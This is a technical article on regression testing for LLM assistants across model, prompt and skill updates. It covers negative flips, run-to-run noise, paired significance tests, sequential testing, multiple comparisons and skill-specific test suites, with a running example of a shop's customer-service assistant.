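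If a signal could predict the flips, a gate could run only the risky cases. Sheng and Lu tested several signals, including the new model's confidence in its answer and measures of how differently the two models treat the same text. No signal was best for every task and update. Confidence worked best on multiple choice. Among the MMLU-Pro questions the old model had answered correctly, it ranked a random flip as riskier than a random non-flip 82–85% of the time. When it wasn't known which questions the old model had answered correctly, the figure fell to 59–63%, where 50% is chance. On harder maths and programming, comparing the two models' probabilities helped more often, though not for every update.

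Many of these signals also need a model's internals, so for now a gate has to run its cases to find the flips.

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times to account for noise. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, accuracy rose by 1.6 points, but while results improved by more than the estimated noise on 11.0% of questions, they worsened by more than that on 10.3%. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, with 15.3% of questions better and 12.7% worse. The evidence for real losses is stronger for Llama, because randomly shuffling the version labels could produce as many losses as Cacioli found for Qwen.

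### What has broken in applications

*Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes a model change at Tursio, an enterprise search product that turns plain questions into database queries. Its developers had refined their prompts until GPT-4-32k passed every regression test. With the same prompts, GPT-4.1 passed 98% of the tests and GPT-4.5-preview passed 97.3%. Because the old model had passed every test, each failure was a negative flip, and the rates are 2% and 2.7% under both definitions. It also meant the tests couldn't show any improvement.

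Both new models misread a column called TIMES_LATE as a time. GPT-4.1 often left out the sorting step when a question contained a phrase such as "over time". OpenAI warned in its guide to GPT-4.1 that the model follows instructions more closely and infers less, so prompts written for other models might need changes. GPT-4.5-preview added remarks such as "could not find" that Tursio's software couldn't interpret.

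New prompts with explicit rules brought GPT-4.1 back to 100%. Tripathi and colleagues, who work for the company, don't give the number of tests, so it is hard to judge how precise these percentages are. They recognised that the old tests protected only existing uses, and built a second set of 110 questions from production.

Output format was a weak point in Anthropic's Claude models too. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) entered 25 programming prompts by hand into the web interface for seven Claude models, repeating each three to five times. Code for database queries and logins stayed stable, but the output changed more on tasks that required JSON, a strict format for data that other programs read. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata, which a person might not mind but which could stop the next program from finding the data.

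Chishti and colleagues don't report failure counts, and some of their comparisons are between large and small models rather than successive versions. Their results show which failures can occur but not how often.

A prompt edit can have the same effect even when the model stays the same. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* tested five prompts on two small models, with 30 cases for each of three tasks. The table shows how many cases Qwen 2.5 passed with three of the prompts.

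| Task | Original prompt | Generic rules added | Full "improved" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting data as JSON | 4 | 22 | 30 |
| Answering with citations | 26 | 9 | 16 |
| Following instructions | 20 | 17 | 19 |
| Total of 90 | 50 | 48 | 65 |

The full prompt raised the total by 15, yet at least ten citation cases must have been negative flips. The generic rules lowered the total by only two, which might be mistaken for noise, but they lowered the citation score by 17. Another prompt, which told the model to respect each task's format, had the highest total, 69, but still lowered the citation score from 26 to 21.

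The large gain in JSON extraction is weak evidence of the improved prompt's quality, because the original prompt did so poorly at that task. The experiment ran each case once per prompt, and its author wrote the prompts, the cases and the checks. The citation checks covered only citation markers and expected terms, so an answer could pass even if its sources didn't support it.

A prompt written for one model sometimes works well with another. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe how the software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering product that handles 5.3 million chats a month. With the old prompt almost unchanged, the five finalist models gave more correct answers than Haiku, by an estimated 5–13 percentage points on Verint's own questions and 5–8 on a public set. The test sets were small, and Casey and colleagues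 compared averages without counting how many answers changed between right and wrong, so the finalists may still have failed on some questions that Haiku answered correctly. Two other candidates were ruled out earlier because they couldn't reliably produce the required output format.

### Reading flips and grouping them

A person can read the shop's 12 negative flips in one sitting, and should do so before anyone decides on the release. For each one, the reader checks whether the new answer is worse or whether the grader or the test case is at fault. If nine of the 12 answers leave out the rule that the shop doesn't take back sale items, the developers know what to fix, and one more line in the prompt may be enough.

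Results by category would also have exposed the problem. Suppose the golden set has 80 cases for each of the shop's five skills:

| Skill | Current version passes | Negative flips | Positive flips | Candidate passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order tracking | 76 | 0 | 4 | 80 |
| Delivery changes | 76 | 1 | 3 | 78 |
| Returns | 78 | 9 | 0 | 69 |
| Refunds | 76 | 2 | 3 | 77 |
| Product advice | 74 | 0 | 6 | 80 |
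| Total | 380 | 12 | 16 | 384 |

The total rises by one point while returns fall from 97.5% to 86.3%. Cacioli also found that Llama 3.1 got worse at physics while it improved in law, psychology and economics, and that Qwen 3 got worse at law while it improved in the other three. A law firm that chose Qwen 3 for its higher average could have ended up with an assistant that was worse at law.

Categories can also be based on types of fault rather than subjects. In *ReCatcher*, Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) sorted faults in generated Python code by type. GPT-4o was up to 50% worse than the older GPT-3.5-turbo at including the declarations and imports its code needed, while readability and maintainability stayed fairly stable across the updates they tested. Muse and colleagues use software to form groups automatically. It looks for related cases that the current version mostly passes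 or mostly fails, then ranks the groups by how likely the change is to have harmed them. In tests on assistants that repair software, it found the harmed groups sooner than checking them in random order.

A gate can then block a candidate that falls below the current version in any category. Verint applied a strict form of this rule by dropping any model that wasn't measurably better than Haiku on both test sets. The same check is useful for prompts. One prompt from an automatic optimiser raised correctness by about eight points on Verint's own questions but didn't raise it on the public set. But small categories give noisy results, and the more categories a gate checks, the more likely one is to fall by chance.

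### Weighing flips by harm

If every flip counts equally, an answer that is too long counts as much as one that costs a customer money. Weighting by traffic, as described in the previous section, can make this worse. Suppose all nine returns flips are among the 40 sale-return cases, which stand for 0.5% of the shop's traffic. Each of those cases then has a weight of 0.05, and each other case about 1.11. The candidate's weighted gain is about 3.5 points because the sale-return cases barely affect the score.

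Each day, the candidate would give about 3,600 more good answers to ordinary questions, but it would also mislead about 112 of the 500 customers who ask about sale returns. The candidate is worse overall if the shop considers a wrong answer about a sale return more than 32 times (3,600 ÷ 112) as harmful as an ordinary failure. That judgment may be right if customers post their jackets back and get no refund.

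Nobody can measure such a weight exactly, so the shop should choose it before seeing the results, when nobody knows which weight would let the release through. Chishti and colleagues propose separate limits for each type of risk, which are easier to agree on. In their example of a programming assistant, database code must pass more than 95% of its tests, every output must have the right format, and security tests must find no violations. They admit that they chose the thresholds in their own experiment by intuition.

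### Flips as the price of a better model

A gate should allow some negative flips. Yan and colleagues point out that copying the old model guarantees zero flips and no improvement. Their two equally accurate networks also show that a zero-flip rule would block a replacement that is just as good. If a candidate fixes 40 cases and breaks 12 of similar importance, it is usually sensible to release it and work on the 12.

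Suppressing flips can also reduce accuracy. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes a way to preserve what an image classifier has already learned, but notes that the method may leave the classifier less accurate on newly added categories. Echterhoff and colleagues saw a similar drop when they trained a new model to stay close to a very poor one. Microsoft's Phi 1 solved only 3.4% of a set of school maths problems, while its successor, Phi 1.5, solved 30.0%. The extra training lowered Phi 1.5's score to 27.0% and prevented almost no flips.

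But when the old and new models were about equally good, the same training reduced flips and raised accuracy. In the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, it cut the flip rate from 10.27% to about 6.1% and raised accuracy from 72.9% to 79.5%, so some flips are avoidable. A company that rents its model usually can't retrain it like this, but it can change its prompts, which is how Tursio got all its newly failing tests to pass again.

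Another option is to keep the old model for the riskiest requests. Sheng and Lu simulated this by sending 10% of the cases back to the old model in three of their tests. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points in one test, or about three of its 164 programming problems. In the other two it stayed level or fell slightly, because some of the cases sent back were ones the new model had fixed.

A company can keep using the old model only while the provider offers it. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) collected 5,139 code changes from public software projects that matched official retirements of models and related services by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Kim estimates that 82% of the moves away from retired models came after the shutdown date. Only 8% of the collected changes altered prompts, and 4.5% mentioned an evaluation or a regression suite. Some teams may have tested without saying so, and many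 of the projects may not have been in active use. But a team that starts testing after the shutdown can't run the old model, so it can't tell which failures are new unless it saved the old answers.

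## How many test cases and runs a verdict needs

Some flips appear even when nothing has changed. If an assistant passes each case with a probability of 0.9, two runs of it will disagree on a given case 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). On the shop's 400 cases, that makes about 36 negative flips and 36 positive ones, all of them noise. Even if each case's pass probability rose from the 99% of the earlier example to 99.9%, a gate that requires a perfect score would block an unchanged version about 33% of the time (1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰).

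A team can measure the noise in its tests by running the current version twice and counting flips as if the second run were a candidate. The count will include any inconsistency in a model grader. Grading one run's stored answers twice shows how much of the noise comes from the grader.

### How much identical runs differ

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores on SWE-bench Verified vary between identical runs. They tested 12 combinations of three open models, two programs for running them as agents and two temperature settings. They ran each combination ten times on all 500 problems, for 60,000 attempts. The gap between a combination's best and worst runs was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A team that tests each version once could therefore see a three-point gain or loss after a change that had no effect.

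Setting the temperature to 0 didn't help. With one of the programs, the standard deviation of Qwen3-32B's score (roughly, its typical distance from the average) rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. The setting can also change what the test measures. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at its usual temperature and 20.4% at 0. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, partly because a case that passes 60% of the time can become one that always passes, and a 40% case one that always fails. The runs then agree, but the score depends more on which cases are in the set.

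Small differences between runs have time to grow in long tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 that were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first went straight to one file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched more widely and solved the problem. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, likewise found the most variation on tasks that involve several applications. In one example, an agent got partway through a task in one run and scored zero in another.

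### Noise from servers and hardware

Server load causes rounding differences that are tiny at first. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that they pass from one layer of the model to the next and from token to token, and can eventually change the answer.

The type and number of chips can also change a model's score. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small models at temperature 0 on 12 setups that combined two types of chip, two or four chips, and three batch sizes. Two were reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. When one of these, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, used a common 16-bit number format, its accuracy on a 30-problem mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the setups. Each problem in that competition is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1.04 points. With 32-bit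 arithmetic, the variation almost disappeared.

Yuan and colleagues also show how a rounding difference can change a word in a model's answer. Where two answers to the same question diverged, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In the other run, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

The scores of agents that run programs also depend on the machine used. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same Claude model under six settings for memory and processing power. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with strict enforcement of the recommended amounts. Raising the limits to as much as three times those amounts mainly prevented crashes and hardly changed the score, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Above that, the agent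 could use solutions that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software libraries. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

Anthropic has also noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, though it hasn't measured the effect. It advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the setups match.

A release gate should run both versions on the same machines during the same hours, alternating between them. A score stored last week for the current version is a poor baseline. The team should also check why runs crashed before discarding them. If the candidate needs more memory than the production servers have, its crashes are a regression.

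### Comparing two versions case by case

Suppose the shop has replaced its golden set with 400 harder questions. The current version passes 368 of them (92%) and the candidate with the shorter answers passes 360 (90%). There are 20 negative flips and 12 positive ones, so the versions disagree on 8% of the cases.

The standard error is the typical size of the error that chance introduces into an estimate. Because both versions answered the same questions, the shop can calculate it from the differences on each case:

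difference = (12 − 20) / 400 = −2.0 points

standard error = √[(0.08 − 0.02²) / 400] = 1.41 points

95% interval = −2.0 ± 1.96 × 1.41 = −4.8 to +0.8 points

If the shop treated the scores as coming from two separate sets of questions, the standard error would be 2.02 points and the interval −6.0 to +2.0. Pairing the scores by question reduces the standard error because the two versions mostly do badly on the same questions. Miller calls this improvement "free", since it needs no extra runs.

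McNemar's test also uses these flips, but ignores cases where the versions agree, because those don't show which version is better. If the versions are equally good, each remaining case is as likely to be a negative flip as a positive one, like the toss of a coin. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which introduces a Yiddish language model, uses the exact form of the test to compare that model with Llama 3.1. The shop's remaining cases split 20 to 12, and 32 coin tosses give at least 20 heads 10.8% of the time. To get below the usual 5% limit, the split would have to be at least 22 to 10.

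That is a one-sided test, which looks only for losses. The two-sided version, which would also count a surprising gain, gives 21.5%.

So 400 cases were too few for the shop to call the candidate either worse or safe. Chance alone could easily produce this result, but the interval includes a loss of 4.8 points, which would mean 4,800 more bad answers a day if the set matches the shop's traffic.

The number needed depends on the power the shop wants, meaning the chance of detecting a real drop of a given size. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the formula is:

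n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (flip rate − drop²) / drop²

With an 8% flip rate and a two-point drop, this gives about 1,230 cases. The next table shows how the number varies.

| Share of cases that flip | To detect a 1-point drop | 2-point drop | 3-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2,470 | 610 | 270 |
| 8% | 4,940 | 1,230 | 540 |
| 16% | 9,890 | 2,470 | 1,090 |

Halving the drop to be detected roughly quadruples the number of cases needed. With its 400 cases, the shop would detect a real two-point drop only about 41% of the time. A starter set of 50 cases can reveal only very large losses. Even if the candidate fixes nothing, it has to break at least five cases, or 10% of the set, before McNemar's test reaches the 5% significance level.

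### "Not shown to be worse" and "shown to be no worse"

The gate still needs a rule for results like the shop's. One option is to promote any candidate that the test hasn't shown to be worse. The shop's candidate would pass, as would 59% of candidates with a real two-point drop. The rule also rewards weak testing, because a team that runs fewer cases is less likely to find a significant loss.

The alternative is a non-inferiority test, which requires evidence that the candidate is worse than the current version by no more than an agreed margin. With a margin of three points, the shop would promote the candidate only if the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval were above −3. Here it is −2.0 − 1.645 × 1.41, or −4.3, so the candidate doesn't pass. Under this rule, small test sets make promotion harder, which gives the team a reason to improve them.

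This protection takes time and money. At an 8% flip rate, a candidate exactly as good as the current version would pass the three-point test about 68% of the time with 400 cases. Raising that to 80% takes about 550 cases, or about 1,240 with a two-point margin.

The shop can combine the two rules by promoting a candidate when the whole interval lies above the margin, blocking it when the whole interval lies below zero, and otherwise holding it for more testing. With a large enough set, both rules can apply at once, because a candidate can be measurably worse and still within the margin. The shop should decide in advance what to do in that case. A margin only makes sense if the shop would accept a loss of that size.

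A margin also lets small losses build up. Ten releases that each lose one point would each pass a test with a three-point margin, but together they would leave the assistant ten points worse. The loose fixed threshold that Breck and colleagues recommend for catching slow decay helps here, as does an occasional comparison with a version from a year ago.

### More cases or more trials

Writing cases takes experts' time, so it is tempting to run the existing ones more often. Miller's formula for the variance (the square of the standard error) shows how far that helps:

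variance = (ω² + σ²_A / K + σ²_B / K) / n

Here n is the number of cases and K is the number of trials per case for each version. The σ² terms measure how much each version's result on a case varies between trials. The ω² term measures how much the real difference between the versions varies from case to case. Adding cases shrinks every term, but adding trials shrinks only the σ² terms.

The shop could estimate these terms by running the current version twice. If the two runs disagree on 5% of cases, and the candidate is equally noisy, the σ² terms add up to 0.05, which leaves about 0.03 of the total for ω². With five trials per case, the shop would need about 610 cases to detect a two-point drop, instead of 1,230. It would have to generate more answers, about 3,060 per version, but experts would have fewer questions to write. Even with unlimited trials, the shop would need about 460 cases.

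Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at typical noise levels, nine runs per version on their 500 problems are enough to detect a two-point difference, and 36 runs are enough to detect a one-point difference. They ask only whether one agent is better on those 500 problems, so the choice of problems adds no uncertainty. Miller, who treats the questions as a sample and draws conclusions about all the questions it could have included, recommends at least 1,000 for a new test.

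For a release gate, the shop may need to know both whether the candidate still handles past incidents and how it would affect customers. For the first, the shop can use repeated trials of its regression suite, because it only wants to know about those incidents and they aren't a random sample. To estimate the effect on customers, it needs a sample of traffic with enough cases.

Many golden sets also contain fewer independent cases than they seem to. Suppose the shop's 400 cases are 100 customer problems, each in four wordings. If the candidate mishandles one wording, it will probably mishandle the others, so the four results carry less information than four unrelated cases. This correlation increases the variance by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With m = 4 and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 2.5, so the 400 cases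 carry only as much information as 160 independent ones. The shop's interval would widen to between −6.4 and +2.4 points.

Miller found this effect in real tests of Anthropic's models. Allowing for the groups tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage, and almost doubled it on a mathematics test with the same questions in several languages. Repeated trials of one case are also a group, so 400 cases with five trials each don't count as 2,000 cases.

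### Passing once and passing every time

When a team runs each case several times, it has to decide how to summarise the results. The average pass rate is called pass@1. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials passes, and pass^k is the chance that all k pass. For a case with m trials and c passes, the estimates are:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If a case passes eight of ten trials, pass@1 is 80%. Pass@3 is 100%, because any three trials must include a pass, and pass^3 is C(8, 3)/C(10, 3) = 56/120, or 47%. The score for a whole test set is the average over its cases.

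These measures can distinguish assistants with the same average. An assistant that always passes half the cases and always fails the rest has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does one that passes every case half the time. The first also has a pass@3 and a pass^3 of 50%, while the second has a pass@3 of 87.5% and a pass^3 of 12.5%. Bjarnason and colleagues found a wide spread in practice. With one of the programs, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%.

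Pass@k suits products that can check an answer and try again, such as a programming assistant that runs the tests on its own code. The shop's customers see the first answer, so pass@1 estimates what share of them get a good one. Pass^k is useful for requirements the assistant must meet every time, such as never refunding the wrong order. But three or five passing runs are weak evidence about a failure that happens once in a thousand conversations. The section on adversarial suites covers such rare failures.

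### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

A team that fixes the number of trials in advance wastes money when the result becomes obvious early. But checking the results along the way and stopping at the first significant one raises the false-alarm rate, because each check is another chance of a false alarm. With ten evenly spaced checks, each at the 5% significance level, the rate is about 19%.

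The statistician Abraham Wald devised the sequential probability ratio test for this problem in the 1940s. It compares two possible pass rates, one acceptable and one not, and keeps a running score of which fits the results better. Take an assistant that should pass 90% of trials, where 80% would be unacceptable. The team accepts a 5% chance of failing a good version and a 10% chance of passing a bad one. The test then works as follows:

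1. Set two limits. The lower one is ln(0.10 / 0.95) = −2.25 and the upper one is ln(0.90 / 0.05) = 2.89. The score starts at 0.
2. Run one trial. If it passes, add ln(0.8 / 0.9) = −0.118 to the score. If it fails, add ln(0.2 / 0.1) = 0.693.
3. If the score has reached the lower limit, stop and pass the version. If it has reached the upper limit, stop and fail it. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

One failure cancels out about six passes. A version with no failures passes after 20 trials, one with a single failure after 26, and one with three failures after 40. Five failures in the first nine trials are enough to fail a version. On average, the test takes about 54 trials when the true pass rate is 90% or 80%, compared with about 100 for a fixed-length test with the same error rates. It takes longest when the true pass rate is between those two values, averaging around 80 trials at 85%.

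The method assumes that trials are independent and have the same chance of passing. Trials aren't independent if the provider caches answers to repeated requests. The chance of passing also changes during the run if a golden set always starts with the easy cases, so the team should shuffle them. This version of the test compares the candidate with a fixed standard. To compare it with the current version instead, the team could run both on each case and test only the flips, where one passes and the other fails. The acceptable rate would be 50% negative flips, and the unacceptable rate could be, say, 65%.

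### AgentAssay

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) builds these ideas into an open-source testing tool. To test a version against a required pass rate, the tool calculates a confidence interval for the version's true pass rate. The verdict is "pass" if the whole interval is at or above the requirement, "fail" if the whole interval is below it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. With a requirement of 85%, an assistant that passes 90% of its trials gets an inconclusive verdict after 50 or 100 trials and a pass after 200. A person reviews inconclusive results, and a failure blocks the release.

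When the tool compares two versions, "pass" means it found no significant drop and ran enough trials to have a good chance of finding one. A team therefore can't pass by testing very little. The rule for "fail" is weaker than Bhardwaj's proof suggests. It requires a significant drop and also an observed drop of at least δ, the smallest loss the team wants to detect. If the true drop is exactly δ, the observed drop will be smaller than δ about half the time by chance. The gate therefore misses about half of such regressions however many trials it runs, although Bhardwaj claims a 90% detection rate at the usual settings.

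Bhardwaj ran 7,605 trials with five models on online shopping, customer support and coding tasks, at a total cost of $227. The sequential test needed 22 trials instead of a fixed 100, or 78% fewer.

That number is close to a best case. Every trial in the comparison passed, and an unbroken run of passes always reaches the limit after the same number of trials, which is why the paper reports 22 with no variation. If the assistant passed 90% of its trials, the team would save about half the trials. Bhardwaj's worked example gives an average of 52 trials for a good version and 34 for a bad one, but the paper's formulas give about 54 for both.

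AgentAssay can also compare whole run records instead of pass rates. It turns each record into a "fingerprint" of 14 numbers, including which tools the agent used, how many steps it took, how long its answer was and what the run cost. A statistical test then checks whether the average fingerprint has changed. Bhardwaj reports that this detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time, while comparing pass rates detected none.

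But the experiment contained no known regression. Every trial passed, so the pass rates correctly showed no loss, and some or all of the fingerprint detections may have been false alarms. Bhardwaj says that experiments with planted regressions are still in preparation. The paper also gives the result as 79% in one place and 86% in another.

Even a reliable fingerprint test would show only that answers had changed, not whether they had got worse. The shop's new prompt is supposed to make answers shorter, so the test would flag it whether or not the answers were good. The method looks more useful for changes that should have no visible effect, such as new serving software.

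The paper's largest claimed saving, 100%, comes from analysing stored records without running the agent again. That can't work for a new candidate, which has no records yet. Bhardwaj acknowledges this and notes that a team can still halve the number of new runs by reusing the current version's records. But if the servers or the rented model have changed since those records were made, this creates the unfair baseline described above.

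### Checking many measures at once

A gate that checks 20 independent measures, each at the 5% level, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). Holm's method limits that chance to at most 5%. It sorts the p-values (the probabilities of results at least this bad by chance) from smallest to largest. The smallest raises an alarm if it is below 0.05/20, the next if it is below 0.05/19, and so on, until the first one that isn't below its limit.

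The earlier candidate raised the shop's total score but broke nine returns cases and fixed none. If a changed case were equally likely to break or be fixed, the probability of all nine breaking would be 0.2%. With five skills to check, Holm's first limit is 0.05/5, or 1%, so the drop in returns is still significant. This assumes that the nine cases are independent. If they are nine wordings of one question about a sale jacket, they are closer to a single case and provide very little evidence of a wider drop, though the shop should still fix the answer.

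Comparing several candidates creates the same problem. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 shared questions, a total of 15 pairs. Conclusions about which model was better held up only when the analysis accounted for both the pairing of questions and the number of comparisons. A team that tries ten prompts and keeps the one with the highest score should also expect that prompt to score lower on new cases, because chance probably raised its original score.

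The software library *evalci* (2026) applies Holm's correction to every comparison, so that a user can't report only the favourable ones. It also offers the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. This method is less strict and suits a list of possible problems to investigate.

Corrections of this kind make real regressions harder to detect, which is too serious a drawback for a measure such as wrong refunds. They also don't help when a candidate must be shown to be no worse on every measure. A bad candidate would then have to pass by chance on each measure where it is worse, so adding measures doesn't make a wrong promotion more likely, but it does make a good candidate more likely to be blocked. A good candidate with an 80% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests would pass all of them only about 1% of the time. Real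 measures overlap, so the true figure would be higher, but the shop would still do better to let only a handful of measures block a release and have a person review the rest.

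## Tests for a single skill of the assistant

Refunds make up 5% of the shop's conversations. Suppose an edit to the refund skill raises the share of refund requests that go wrong from 5% to 25%. The number of customers who get a bad answer about a refund rises from about 250 a day to about 1,250, but the overall failure rate rises by only one percentage point (5% × 20 points).

A golden set of 400 cases that mirrors the shop's traffic has 20 refund cases, so the expected number of refund failures rises from one to five, which lowers the total score by one point. If 8% of all cases flip, as in the last section's example, a test of the total score would detect that drop only about 17% of the time. In a suite of 100 refund cases, failures would rise from about 5 to about 25. Even if the two versions failed entirely different cases, with 25 negative flips and 5 positive ones, chance would produce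 a split that uneven only about once in 6,000 tries.

A test suite for one skill, such as refunds, can also show whether the assistant followed the skill's instructions badly or never opened them. These two faults look alike in golden-set results.

### How an assistant chooses a skill

A skill is a folder whose main file starts with a name and a short description, followed by the full instructions. At first the model sees only the names and descriptions of the installed skills. It opens a skill's full instructions if it judges that the skill fits the request. This way the model doesn't load long instructions until it needs them, but even excellent instructions are useless if the description doesn't match what customers ask for.

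Suppose a customer writes, "The blender arrived cracked and I want my money back." If the refund skill's description is just "Processes refunds", the model may open the returns skill or answer without any skill. Agent Skills, a website that documents the skill file format, notes that a model may also ignore a matching skill because the task looks easy enough to do without it. Or the model may open the refund skill, skip the step that looks up the purchase, and refund the wrong amount. A better description would fix the wrong choice of skill but not the skipped step.

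In *Skill-Use*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured separately how often models open a relevant skill and how well they then follow it. They gave eight models 177 tasks, each with a relevant skill, and ran them in two harnesses (the programs that connect a model to its files and tools). They counted only instructions that a strong model wouldn't have followed without reading the skill. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 opened the skill in 94% of runs and GLM-5.1 in only 32%. Once they opened it, both followed about 64% of the prescribed steps, so GLM-5.1's problem was mainly noticing that a skill applied.

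The harness also affected how many of the skill's steps the model followed. GPT-5.5 opened the skill in 97% of runs in both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, but followed 63% of the steps in Claude Code and 49% in Codex. So a skill that passed its tests in another company's harness still needs testing in the shop's own.

Models also open skills they don't need. Han and colleagues wrote 53 tasks that shared a topic with a skill but didn't call for its procedure. The six models they tested agreed on all but nine tasks. On those nine, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which were among the best at using relevant skills, each wrongly opened the skill seven times. A suite containing only requests that call for the skill would have missed these errors.

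### A test file for one skill

*Testing Agent Skills Systematically with Evals* (Kundel and Chua, 2026), an OpenAI guide from January, starts with a file of 10 to 20 requests, each marked with whether it should invoke the skill. The example skill sets up a small demo web app. One request names the skill, another describes the job without naming it, and a third hides the same job among other details. The file also includes a request to restyle an existing app, which should not invoke the skill because the agent might then build a new app next to the one the user wanted to change.

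The shop's file for the refund skill could start like this:

| Request | Type | Should the refund skill load? |
|---|---|---|
| Use the refund skill for order 1182. | Explicit | Yes |
| The kettle never came. I want my money back. | Implicit | Yes |
| We leave on Friday and the tent has no poles, so I bought another one in town. Can you put the £80 back on my card? | Contextual | Yes |
| Where's my parcel? If it isn't here tomorrow I'll want a refund. | Negative | No |

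Customers don't know the skills' names, so the explicit request serves only to diagnose failures. If it works and the implicit one doesn't, the skill's description is probably at fault. If both fail, the skill may not be installed properly. The negative request is useful because it contains the word "refund" but needs order tracking, whereas a question about the weather would pass with almost any description.

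Agent Skills suggests testing each skill with about 20 requests, roughly half of which should not load it, and running each request three times. A request that should load the skill passes if the skill loads in more than half of its runs. That is reasonable for someone drafting a skill's description, but too loose for a release gate. If a request that used to load the skill every time now does so only 70% of the time, it would still pass 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3), although three in ten customers who make that request would be answered without the skill. The gate should compare the new version's loading rate over all the requests with the current version's.

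After checking whether the skill loaded, Kundel and Chua check what the agent did. Codex can save a run as a list of events, and a short program searches that list for the command that installs the app's components and checks that the expected files exist. For qualities that can't be checked with code, such as whether the app follows the team's style, a model grader fills in a form with fixed fields. Later checks might count commands, to catch an agent repeating the same steps, or look for stray files.

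For a refund, the shop would check that the run record shows a purchase lookup before the payment and that the database shows exactly one refund of the right amount. Kundel and Chua's checks can also require commands in a set order. Anthropic's warning against prescribing steps (see the section on golden sets) still applies, but the order matters here because a lookup after the payment can't prevent a mistake. For the negative requests, the database should show no refund.

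Each time a developer corrects the skill by hand, Kundel and Chua add the case to the file. Developers who also use the file to reword the description need to set some requests aside. Agent Skills recommends revising the description with about 60% of the requests and choosing the best version by its results on the rest. It also advises against copying keywords from failed requests into the description, because that may fix only those phrasings.

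### With and without the skill

Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* describes tools, released in March 2026, that run the same requests with and without a skill. Each run uses a fresh session so that nothing carries over. The tools record the pass rate, time and token use. If the model passes without the skill, the skill may have become unnecessary.

Anthropic expects that to happen mainly to skills that teach a model a technique. For example, it had to improve its own PDF skill because Claude struggled to place text on forms without marked fields. A later model might manage that without the skill. The shop's refund skill is different because it contains the shop's own rules, such as requiring a manager's approval for refunds over £200. Even a more capable model would need the skill to supply those rules.

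For a release gate, comparing the edited skill with its previous version matters more than comparing it with no skill. Suppose the assistant passes 60 of the 100 refund cases without the skill, 95 with the previous version and 75 with the edited one. The comparison with no skill would show a gain of 15 points, even though the edit lowered the pass rate by 20 points.

Anthropic's tools can also compare two versions blind. A model picks the better of two answers without being told which version produced each, so it can't favour one for being labelled "new". Agent Skills recommends this method for qualities such as organisation and polish, alongside pass-or-fail checks. The checks are still needed because a judge that isn't given the order's value may prefer a well-written message that promises the wrong refund.

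Agent Skills also recommends removing checks that pass both with and without the skill, because they don't show what the skill adds. A release gate should keep some of them. For example, the assistant may already refuse to refund a stranger's order without the skill, but a badly worded edit to the skill could cause it to issue the refund. NVIDIA, which evaluates the skills it publishes for its products, keeps a security score for this reason. The score averaged 97 out of 100 without the skills and 98 with them, so it is of little use for measuring their benefits, but a drop would warn of a possible security problem.

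### SkillsBench

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the with-and-without comparison to measure how much skills help in general. It has 87 tasks, selected from 400 submissions, in eight fields including finance, cybersecurity and natural science. People wrote the skills for a class of problems rather than for one task, and reviewers rejected skills that gave away a solution. The tasks don't mention the skills, so the agent has to find them. Code checks the results. The researchers ran every task three times with skills and three times without on each of 18 combinations of model and harness, for a total of 9,396 runs.

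On average, skills raised the pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, but the gains ranged from 4.1 to 25.7 points. The average probably overstates what a typical skill adds, because the reviewers also rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. NVIDIA reported larger gains in August 2026, with average correctness rising from 46 to 87 out of 100 across more than 300 skills. Its tool generates test tasks for each skill, and those tasks may favour the skill. NVIDIA also tested most skills with only one attempt per task, so their individual scores are noisy.

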